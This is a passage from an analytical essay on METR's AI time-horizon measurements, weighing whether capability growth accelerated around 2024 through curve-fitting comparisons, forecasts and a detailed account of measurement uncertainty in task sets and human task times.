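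If horizons had doubled every 210 days, except for one jump of two doublings when o1-preview came out in September 2024, lines fitted to evenly spaced releases up to Claude Opus 4.5 would give a doubling time of 183 days starting from GPT-2, 129 days from GPT-4 and 119 days from GPT-4o. The first two are close to METR's figures, even though the pace in this hypothetical series is the same before and after the jump.

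Starting the window after the suspected jump separates the two explanations. If a jump were the only change, the doubling time from o1 onward would return to the long-run average of about 210 days. For the records from o1 to Opus 4.5, it is 114 days. Growth after the jump was almost twice as fast as the long-run average, so a jump alone can't explain the data. Adding GPT-4o to the same window shortens the doubling time to 92 days, close to METR's 89, so METR's figure partly reflects the steep climb to o1 rather than the pace afterwards.

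### When did the pace change?

One analyst on an online forum fitted a line with a single bend to METR's time horizons for record-setting models since 2019, and it had a lower BIC than a straight line. The analyst then refitted both shapes a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models, and the bent line remained the better fit. The median date of the bend was late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between late February and early May 2024. Five percent fell at the start of 2023 or earlier, and almost none fell after mid-May 2024.

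Those dates seem to rule out reasoning models as the cause of the faster pace, because o1-preview came out only in September 2024. The analyst also noticed that several models without long written reasoning already lay on the faster line. But a bent line can't jump, so fitting one to a sudden rise makes the steep part start too early. In the worked example with ten releases, the best bend falls in February 2024, even though the horizon stayed at five minutes or less until GPT-4o in May. This method would therefore find an early bend if reasoning models caused both a jump and a faster pace.

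The analyst later fitted separate lines to models with and without long reasoning, including releases that set no record, and considered the result good evidence for the role of reasoning. Developers may have expanded reinforcement learning at the same time, and this method can't separate the two effects. Removing models at random also can't reveal errors caused by the tasks themselves. If METR's tasks of around ten minutes happen to be unusually hard for their length, every model's horizon in that range shifts, whichever models are included.

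### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

The most thorough published comparison is *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI. It covers four measures. The first is the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon on TH1.1. The second is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Epoch built two more indexes for the study, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

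Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, t is the number of years since the first model in the data, and y is the score or, for METR's data, the logarithm of the horizon.

| Curve | Formula | Meaning for time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant doubling time |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a new pace, or both |
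| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with one break if BIC favors it | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c · ln t) | Doubling time shortens very gradually |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Doublings per year rise by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Doubling time shortens at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) | The rise in doublings per year itself speeds up |
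| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | Horizon becomes infinite at t₀ |

The choice of data points can affect which curve fits best, so Epoch prepared the data in four ways. The first version included only releases that set a record, and the second included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, one by holding the best score flat until the next record and the other by drawing a straight line between records. The straight-line version prevents a burst of releases from counting as faster progress merely because it adds more points.

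To test the curves, Epoch fitted them to an early part of the data and predicted the rest. For time horizons, the first fit used AI models released up to January 2024. Epoch then added one observation, fitted the curves again, and repeated this through the rest of the data. It measured errors for predictions at several distances ahead, but chose in advance to rank the curves by their average error on data up to six months ahead. Six months is long enough for a real forecast and still leaves many forecasts to score, even though the data cover a short period.

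Epoch also checked how easily the ranking changed when it removed single models, or blocks covering a tenth of a daily series. It counted among the best any curve that ranked above the original top curve in at least 5% of these trials.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress was faster than a single line fitted to the data from 2023 onward would predict. Across those three, splitting the data into reasoning and non-reasoning models did best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models, which is both a level jump and a slope change. The result held for all four ways of preparing the data.

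WeirdML V2 showed no break, and one straight line predicted it best. This may be because models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a real break.

Epoch could not determine the growth rate. On each individual measure, several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Some of those curves imply that the pace has settled, and others that it is still rising. The cause is also uncertain because, within the same few months, developers began using more computing power when models answer, expanded reinforcement learning and trained models to write out their reasoning. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of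 programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

The reasoning split's success also needs careful interpretation because nearly every new record after o1 came from a reasoning model. A forecast from the split therefore uses a line through the recent records and ignores the older ones, so any method that drops old data would share much of its advantage. In addition, Epoch chose its eight curves in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had mattered. The test shows that the split would have predicted well, but nobody could have known in early 2024 to divide the models there.

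### Four curves with the same past and different futures

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, reaches a more skeptical conclusion. METR estimates the horizons first and then the trend, whereas the reanalysis uses item response theory to estimate task difficulty, model ability and the trend together. In its model, difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human takes, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The reanalysis tries four paths for ability over time, which are a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law, and an S-curve that levels off.

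All four paths fit the TH1.1 data about equally well. The author estimated how well each one predicts results left out of the fit, and the scores differed by at most about six points. With the straight line, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1 months). However, the paths give very different forecasts. The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach one working month and 125 working years. The author associates the longer threshold with forecasts of when AI could automate coding from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

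| Path of ability | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |

The S-curve almost never reaches a horizon of one month or 125 years. The average dates from the other three span ten months for the one-month horizon and more than two and a half years for the 125-year horizon. The two horizons are about ten and a half doublings apart, which the straight line covers in 46 months and the quadratic curve in 25.

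The author also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at a fixed date. The estimated date barely moved from the author's initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power law could have bent either upward or downward, and the data showed no evidence of a slowdown, although the S-curve fit as well as the other curves.

This result conflicts with Epoch's less directly than it seems to. The main analysis uses little data from before the bend, and the author says that a line with a break near o1 looks better than a plain line on METR's older charts. With the TH1 data added, none of the smooth curves fit the visible kink around Claude 3.5 Sonnet well. The author never fitted a broken line, because each statistical model takes a long time to run. The reanalysis therefore shows that we can't tell whether growth kept accelerating after the change, but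 it doesn't settle whether a change occurred. In a reply, Thomas Kwa of METR guessed that a straight line and a power law with a slight upward curve would fit best over the whole period since 2019.

In the reanalysis, the 80% horizon also depends heavily on whether it is defined for a task of average difficulty for its length or for a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length. The two definitions give the same 50% horizon because the harder and easier tasks cancel out. At 80%, the random-task definition gives a shorter horizon because hard tasks lower the average chance of success more than easy tasks raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gives 21 minutes by the average-difficulty definition and 48 seconds by the random-task definition, compared with METR's original figure of about 15 minutes.

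Kwa objected to the suggestion that METR ignores the hard tasks, because every task of a given length enters METR's fit and the spread in difficulty already flattens the success curve. The author accepted that METR's method does not match the average-difficulty definition. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The statistician suspected that the much shorter figures came from tasks whose human times are only estimates. If an estimate is badly wrong, a statistical model that treats it as exact will mistake the error for a real difference in difficulty.

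The dispute matters less for the shape of the trend than the gap between 48 seconds and 21 minutes suggests, because a factor common to all models doesn't change the line's slope. The author estimates that forecast dates move by no more than about a year. That is slightly too low for the straight line, whose date for an 80% horizon of one month moves by 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030. The quadratic curve's date moves by 11 months.

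### Extrapolating from February 2025

A forecast tests the long-run trend more directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out on 24 February 2025 with a horizon of 60 minutes on TH1.1, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. With the 207-day doubling time from the 2025 paper, the horizon should have grown by a factor of 2^(346/207), or 3.2, to about 3.2 hours. METR's estimate was 12 hours, as Lee reports, and the lower end of its interval was 5.3 hours.

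| Doubling time | Predicted horizon on 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.2 hours |
| 165 days | 4.3 hours |
| 131 days | 6.2 hours |
| 109 days | 9.0 hours |
| 89 days | 14.8 hours |

The long-run pace fails this check. Even a doubling time of 166 days, the fast end of the paper's interval, gives only 4.2 hours. Measurement error could explain the 207-day forecast's miss only if several errors combined. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was 106 minutes, the top of its interval, the forecast rises to 5.6 hours, just inside the range for Opus 4.6.

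The check can't distinguish among the faster rates, because doubling times of 131 and 89 days both give horizons well inside the interval, which ran up to 66 hours. It also can't show whether growth was smooth during the year, because a steady doubling every 97 days would have produced the same 12-hour horizon as slow growth with a large jump at the end.

### The case for each reading

The steady exponential has the longest record. METR's line begins with GPT-2 in 2019, and its doubling time changed only from 207 to 196 days when METR added the models of 2025. On data up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fit much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbolic curve. METR also rejected an S-curve, because horizons showed no sign of slowing and tiny changes in the data would have greatly changed the predicted ceiling. A supporter of the steady exponential can treat the slow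 year after GPT-4 and the fast growth after o1 as deviations that cancel out over a long enough period. But METR's comparisons did not include a line with a break. A long-run average can also fit the whole period but forecast the next year poorly, as it did for Opus 4.6.

Epoch's study and the essay *METR Time Horizons* support a single change of pace around 2024. This reading explains the slow year, the climb to o1 and the faster growth that followed, and it connects them to a known change in how developers train models. If it is right, the new pace should hold for a while. The 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update fits this, as it is about the same as the pace from o1 to Opus 4.6. The essay also predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, which has not happened so far.

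General capability scores show a similar trend. Epoch puts growth on the ECI at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the two rates imply doubling times of 130 and 111 days. The second rate is 17% higher, which could be a mild acceleration, but the models and the version of the index also differ.

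The AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast, *AI 2027*, expected acceleration to continue along a superexponential curve, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less, three doublings take 10.8 months, compared with 12 at a steady four-month pace. Ten doublings take 26 months instead of 40, and the horizon becomes infinite at 40 months. A superexponential curve can therefore look almost the same as a steady exponential for a year and then rise far above it.

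The curve the group drew was too steep. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that it showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.5 ended the year at 27 minutes on the same task set, a ninth of the forecast. But Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, so AI reached the forecast level in April 2026, about four months late.

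By November 2026 the gap was wide again. Naam notes that the original curve predicted AI would by then complete tasks that take people months. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, estimated 30 to 40 hours based on Anthropic's internal capability index. The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts. The original curve's failure doesn't rule out slower acceleration. In the Bayesian reanalysis, the curves that bend upward reach a one-month horizon between November 2027 and January 2028.

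METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic gives stronger support for continuing acceleration. Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the speedup to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The data include models Anthropic had not released, whose training runs finished between July and October 2026. If AI does speed up AI research, growth should keep accelerating as the models improve, whereas a single switch to reasoning models would speed it up only once.

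The 1.9 is the ratio of two slopes, so it depends on the earlier period as much as the later one. METR itself cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR therefore gave a wider range than the statistical interval, and would accept a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Naam adds that Anthropic spent part of the period catching up with its competitors. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier, but it has to slow down once it leads. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

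Some people think these data can't settle the question. The Bayesian reanalysis found that four different paths fit equally well, so the choice between them depends on prior beliefs. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises a more fundamental objection: a benchmark may show that one model is better than another without showing how much better, because a small step in score can correspond to a large gain in ability or to almost none. If the scores only rank the models, "accelerating" has no definite meaning, because stretching the vertical axis could turn a straight line into a curve without changing the models' order.

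The objection is weaker for time horizons than for most benchmarks. A horizon is measured in units of time, and whether a model completes half of all month-long tasks doesn't depend on the axis. Smoothly stretching the axis can also create only a gentle curve, not a jump or a sharp bend. If the data showed that the pace changed suddenly in 2024, the choice of axis therefore couldn't explain it. But ten or so noisy records can't distinguish a sharp bend from a gentle one.

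Whether growth is continuing to accelerate should become easier to settle with time. In the Bayesian reanalysis, if growth is steady, the 95% interval for reaching a one-month horizon begins in March 2028. The quadratic curve's average date for reaching it is four months earlier.

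## How uncertain each measured horizon is

METR's 95% intervals have usually run from about half the estimated horizon to about twice it, and they are wider for the newest models. Successive records in 2025 differed by factors of 1.5 to 2, so the uncertainty in a single horizon is about as large as the steps people interpret as bursts or slowdowns. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says the true value could be 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

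### Too few tasks near the limit

A measured horizon depends most on tasks of about the same length, because a model completes nearly all much shorter tasks and fails nearly all much longer ones. METR has few such tasks for recent models. TH1 contained only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range that included the record horizon for most of 2025. TH1.1 has 228 tasks, but only five take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours.

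If each of those 14 tasks counts as one success or failure and the model's true success rate is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.25/14), or 13 percentage points. Doubling a model's horizon raises its success rate on tasks near the limit by only about 15 points. The fitted curve is more precise because it also uses results on shorter and longer tasks, but luck on a handful of tasks can still move a horizon by a large fraction of a doubling.

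Running each task more times does little to reduce the uncertainty in a measured horizon. GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. If it succeeded half the time on the rest, six attempts at one task would give about as much information about its success rate at that length as 1.4 attempts at separate tasks. A hundred attempts at one task would be equivalent to only 1.5 attempts at separate tasks.

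Models also tend to succeed or fail on related tasks together. Nguyen and Fithian report that the 228 tasks belong to 79 families, so there are fewer independent tests than tasks. A weakness in one kind of work can therefore look like a limit on task length. On TH1, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed nearly 60% of tasks of one to two hours but none of those of two to four hours. The set had only about six tasks of that longer length, most of them apparently from cybersecurity contests. Those failures pulled the curve down, and it crossed 50% at just under an hour.

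Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in TH1.1, so its horizon estimate depended on very few failures. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the first estimate from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. A drop to 8 hours would be 0.86 doublings, or about three months of growth at METR's latest pace. Kinniment and colleagues designed TH2 to measure longer horizons.

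### How METR calculates an interval

METR cannot repeat its study with hundreds of new tasks, so it imitates the effect by resampling the tasks it has. The method, called a hierarchical bootstrap, works as follows for each model:

1. Draw task families at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some families come up several times, and each has about a 37% chance of not coming up at all.
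2. Draw tasks in the same way within each chosen family, and then attempts within each chosen task.
3. Recalculate the weights, fit a new curve and record the horizon.
4. Repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

Most resamples give similar horizons when a model fails tasks of many lengths, but if it fails only a few long ones, some resamples contain hardly any failures, and their curves reach 50% far beyond the longest task. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so lopsided, with an upper end of 66 hours, more than twice the length of any task in the set. Adding long tasks greatly reduces this uncertainty. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its estimate on TH1, and doubling the number of tasks of eight hours or more allowed METR to reduce this to 2.3 times.

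The bootstrap captures the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of error. But it treats the human times as exact and the logistic curve as the right shape, so mistakes in either can put the true horizon outside the interval.

### The March 2026 correction

METR discovered one such mistake in early 2026. Its software did not simply find the curve that best fit the results. It maximized

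C · (weighted log-likelihood) − b²

where b is the slope of the curve and C was 10. The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits. The second term is a form of regularization, a common technique that discourages extreme parameter values. Here it pulled every slope towards zero and made the curves too shallow.

A shallow curve lengthens a strong model's estimated horizon, because most of the evidence comes from tasks shorter than that horizon. If a model succeeds on 75% of four-hour tasks, its curve falls to 50% at 10.4 hours with a slope of 0.8 and at 14.2 hours with a slope of 0.6. For a weak model, most of the evidence comes from failures on longer tasks, so a shallow curve crosses 50% at too short a task length. The mistake therefore lowered the oldest horizons and raised the newest, which made growth look slightly too fast. The correction of 3 March cut recent 50% horizons by up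 to 20%, or a third of a doubling, and changed earlier ones less.

Later that month, METR examined how much other reasonable choices would change the results. The corrected curves can still be too shallow, because a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks and models sometimes fail them. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the model achieves 90%, flattening the whole curve improves the fit. METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. This improved its results but lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9.

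METR then tried about a dozen alternatives, including curves with a maximum success rate of 99.5%, curves that fall more gradually at the ends, and simple rolling averages. For Opus 4.6, the estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. Most alternatives shortened recent 50% horizons, by up to 35%, and many lengthened 80% horizons, by up to 100%.

METR compared the alternatives by hiding one task family at a time and predicting the results on it. The predictions were best when every model had the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian reached the same conclusion using different checks, with the shared slope beating METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. METR's figures imply that a shared slope lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over eight. The choice of curve affects other models less, so part of Opus 4.6's lead comes from the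 standard method.

Another concern is that a model may have seen the answers to public tasks in training. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families that TH1 took from HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks. He found that 11 included tasks with public solutions and another 10 included public tasks without public solutions. METR tested the effect on TH1.1 by leaving out 34 tasks whose statements and solutions it knew to be public. Most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, some up and some down. This is evidence against widespread memorization, though METR's list appears narrower than Witkin's.

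Opus 4.6 was the exception, with its horizon falling from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks. Four machine-learning research tasks account for almost all of the drop. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts at each task, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. METR thinks the gains are real because Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimization problems elsewhere.

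Even so, those four tasks largely determine whether Opus 4.6 looks like a burst. If Opus 4.5's horizon stayed at 320 minutes without the public tasks, the gain between the two models would shrink from a factor of 2.2 to 1.3, and the implied doubling time would rise from 62 days to 170. The 320-minute figure predates the March correction, so a consistent comparison would probably show a gain somewhat above 1.3, but removing the tasks would still reduce the gain substantially.

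### How reliable are the human times?

METR typically has about four human attempts per task, and for 29% of tasks it uses an expert's estimate instead of measured times. METR compared repeated attempts at the same tasks and found that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. For estimates, the factor is four. Taking the geometric mean of four successful attempts reduces the factor from three to about 1.65, but the longest tasks rarely have that many. Lee calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour.

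Random errors in human times tend to inflate the horizons of models that complete the longest tasks. Some tasks rank among the longest only because their recorded times are too high, so the longest tasks are probably easier than they appear. When METR capped every task at eight hours, recent 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%.

METR also tried SIMEX, which involves adding extra noise to the human times, measuring how the horizons change, and extrapolating back to estimate the horizons without noise. This cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The result is very uncertain. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain left the horizon unchanged in some simulations and more than doubled it in others.

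Even the full 36% would leave growth since o1 much faster than the long-run trend of one doubling about every seven months. It would remove 0.64 doublings from the 4.2 between o1 and Opus 4.6, lengthening the average doubling time from 102 to 121 days.

Witkin's more basic objection is that the people METR timed were too few and too unrepresentative to show how long engineers in general would take. For the 97 HCAST tasks in the original study, METR used 286 successful attempts, or about three per task, and it recruited mainly through its employees' professional networks. It also paid people by the hour, which Witkin argues rewards slow work.

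The pay scheme also included bonuses that encouraged speed. On a task with an average time of four hours and a rate of $75 an hour, someone who succeeds in four hours earns $300 in wages and a $150 bonus for success. Someone who succeeds in three hours earns $225 in wages, the same $150 bonus and, if they are the fastest, another $300. People who expected to be fastest had a strong reason to hurry, while the others could still earn more by taking longer.

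Witkin is right that the sample is too narrow to show how long a typical engineer needs, but this matters less for the shape of the trend. If METR's professionals were twice as fast as typical engineers on tasks of every length, restating the horizons for typical engineers would double them all and leave the ratios between models' horizons unchanged.

METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its task times, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses these failures to fit a success curve for people as well as for AI models. It defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which the model is more reliable than people. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

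Most of that difference could come from the geometry of two crossing curves. If the model's curve has slope b₁ and the human curve a flatter slope b₂, each doubling of the model's 50% horizon moves the crossing point by b₁/(b₁ − b₂) doublings. With slopes of 0.6 and 0.43, the crossing point would grow about three and a half times as fast as the 50% horizon, which is roughly the reported difference. Errors would grow by the same factor, so an error of half a doubling in the 50% horizon would become almost two doublings at the crossing point. The measure is useful for comparing models with human reliability, but this magnified error makes it poorly suited to detecting jumps.

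### What changed between TH1 and TH1.1

METR changed its task set in January 2026, and the results show how far horizons can move when the models stay the same. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Some of the revised tasks got new human times, and some got clearer instructions or better scoring. The figures below are in minutes and predate the March correction.

| Model | TH1 (95% interval) | TH1.1 (95% interval) | Change |
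|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4, November version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs. Only the November version of GPT-4 has a new estimate outside its old interval. Both GPT-4 estimates fall in a range where longer tasks are about as hard for AI as shorter ones, so a small change in results can change the horizon a lot.

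The revision from TH1 to TH1.1 lowered the horizon estimates for early models and raised those for later ones, which made the trend steeper. In the 986 days between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on TH1 and 6.5 times on TH1.1, so the average doubling time fell from 172 days to 151. About four-fifths of the extra growth comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4, which was almost three years old at the time of the revision, and the rest comes from the higher estimate for Opus 4.5.

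### Which errors can create or hide a jump?

Many disputes about human times are about errors that multiply all horizons by the same factor. Such errors can't create a jump between models. For example, using the ordinary average of successful attempts instead of the geometric mean would lengthen measured tasks by about 25%. The factor of 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis is 1.2 doublings, so at METR's latest pace, an error of that size would shift the date of any milestone by a little over four months.

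In the same reanalysis, allowing for uncertain human times widened the intervals around individual horizons by only 14% and changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But the reanalysis varied only the human times, not the choice of curve or tasks, which can change Opus 4.6's horizon much more than the horizons of earlier models.

Errors in task times that grow with task length can change the measured growth rate of horizons. Tom Cunningham of METR points out that most of the longer tasks have only estimated times. If METR has consistently overestimated or underestimated them, it could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025. METR expects little effect on the long-run doubling time, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. That argument is weaker for a single year, when the record horizon may rise only about eightfold.

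ErnestScribbler raises the untested concern that METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would also cause an error that grows with task length. If recorded times were a further 20% too short for each tenfold increase in true length, a measured doubling time of 110 days would correspond to a true one of 99. This bias would understate growth, whereas the noise in human times probably exaggerates it for the newest models.

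The error in a step is usually smaller than the separate intervals suggest, because METR gives both models the same tasks. An unusually easy set of long tasks raises both horizons and partly cancels out in the comparison. If the two intervals extend s₁ and s₂ doublings to either side, and the errors have correlation r, the interval for the step extends

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2r · s₁ · s₂)

doublings to either side. When each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two, s₁ and s₂ are both 1. Independent errors then make the step uncertain by 1.4 doublings. A correlation of 0.5 reduces this to 1 doubling, and a correlation of 0.8 to about 0.6. METR runs its bootstrap separately for each model, so its published intervals do not show how strong the correlation is. To find out, one could draw the same tasks for both models in each resample and record the ratio of their horizons. METR's own judgment is that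 comparisons are only "a bit" more precise than single estimates.

The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shows how little one pair of models can settle. Starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the doubling times from METR's different periods give these predictions for Opus 4.6, which came out 73 days later:

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|
| 89 days | 9.4 hours |
| 131 days | 7.9 hours |
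| 207 days | 6.8 hours |

All three predictions lie inside Opus 4.6's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so this step doesn't rule out any of them. Even a prediction of no growth, 5.3 hours, falls at the interval's lower edge. Opus 4.6's better results on the same tasks make no growth unlikely, but they can't show which of the three rates is right.

Growth rates are easier to distinguish when the measurements are further apart. If the measured step between two models is uncertain by one doubling in either direction, the models have to be about five months apart before the steps predicted from doubling times of 89 and 207 days differ by that much. For doubling times of 89 and 131 days, they have to be about nine months apart. Most records since o1 came less than four months after the previous one.

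By this standard, the increase in time horizon from GPT-4o to o1 is hard to explain as measurement error, because it was 1.4 doublings larger than expected from a 131-day doubling time.

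## Whether doubling the horizon always means the same gain

A rise from 5 minutes to 40 covers the same distance on METR's chart as a rise from 90 minutes to 12 hours, because both are three doublings. They are equal gains in ability only if each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. If difficulty barely rises over some range of task lengths, a small gain in ability can move a model's horizon across the whole range, and the chart will show a jump.

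### How difficulty rises with human time

In METR's formula, the log-odds of success fall by a fixed amount b each time the task length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian drop that assumption and let the data determine the relationship:

logit p = a − b · f(log₂ t)

Here f is a spline, a smooth curve made of short pieces joined end to end, and it is constrained never to fall. The steeper f is, the more difficulty each doubling of task length adds, and where f is flat, longer tasks are no harder for AI. All 26 AI systems share f and b, and only their ability a differs. METR had already tried a separate spline for each system, which predicted no better than the straight line, but a shared curve can use every system's results at once.

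A second version estimates the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from how long the task takes humans, the task's family, and the successes and failures of all the systems. It also accounts for the fact that a system's repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result. In 83% of cases, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if they had been independent.

Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions by cross-validation. They held back a fifth of the task families at a time, so that a method couldn't score well just because it had been fitted to a close variant of a task. Both versions scored better than a straight line with a shared slope on all 12 measures, which combined four ways of scoring the predictions with three ways of weighting the tasks. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the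 strongest systems, the curve and the straight line give nearly the same predictions.

The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that all tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are equally hard, and that one model succeeds on 45% of them and its successor on 55%. The first model's horizon would be just under 2 minutes and the second's just over 30. Where the slope is 0.6, METR's average, the same gain in log-odds would lengthen the horizon by a factor of only 1.6.

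The best models crossed this range in 2024, going from GPT-4o's published horizon of 5 minutes to o1's 40. METR's straight-line fit uses results on tasks of every length, so a published horizon of 5 minutes doesn't guarantee that the model succeeds on half of 5-minute tasks. For some systems in the flat range, the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. So even if difficulty were completely flat up to 30 minutes, we couldn't conclude from the published horizons that only the last 0.4 of the three doublings required extra ability.

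Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their estimates of ability without converting them to minutes. After a simple rescaling, the estimates matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996. The typical mismatch was about 6% of the spread between models, far too small to account for a climb of three doublings. METR's chart therefore works well as a chart of ability, but its labels are unreliable between about 2 and 30 minutes. The climb to o1 remains a large gain in ability. A chart of the task lengths at which success actually crosses 50% would show models passing through the flat range even faster.

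The close match is partly luck, because it depends on the flat stretch being short compared with the whole scale, which runs from seconds to 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth itself, since their estimates do not use release dates and the trend appears only when they plot the results against time.

The steps between records since o1 all lie above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of the time humans take. From there up to about 30 hours, each doubling of the horizon therefore represents about the same gain. Nobody knows whether this continues on longer tasks, such as those Kinniment and colleagues added in TH2. If difficulty starts to rise more slowly somewhere beyond 30 hours, steady progress will look like a burst as models cross that range, or like a plateau if difficulty rises faster.

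Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI, however long or short the task is. When METR applied its method to questions about videos, the time people needed was only weakly related to whether AI systems succeeded, so a large jump in horizon on such tasks could be almost meaningless as a measure of progress.

### A doubling as a cut in the failure rate

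Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes a simple reason why a modest improvement can double a horizon. He supposes that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of completing a task of t minutes is then

success = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with h as the half-life. The formula would hold for agents if a long task were a chain of subtasks, each with the same independent chance of ending the attempt. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of completing one day's work thus has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work in a row.

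If the chance of failure per minute is p, the horizon is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p) minutes. The table starts with a 1% chance and halves it three times.

| Chance of failure per minute | 50% horizon | Success on a one-hour task | Success on an eight-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 min | 55% | 0.8% |
| 0.5% | 138 min | 74% | 9% |
| 0.25% | 277 min | 86% | 30% |
| 0.125% | 554 min | 93% | 55% |

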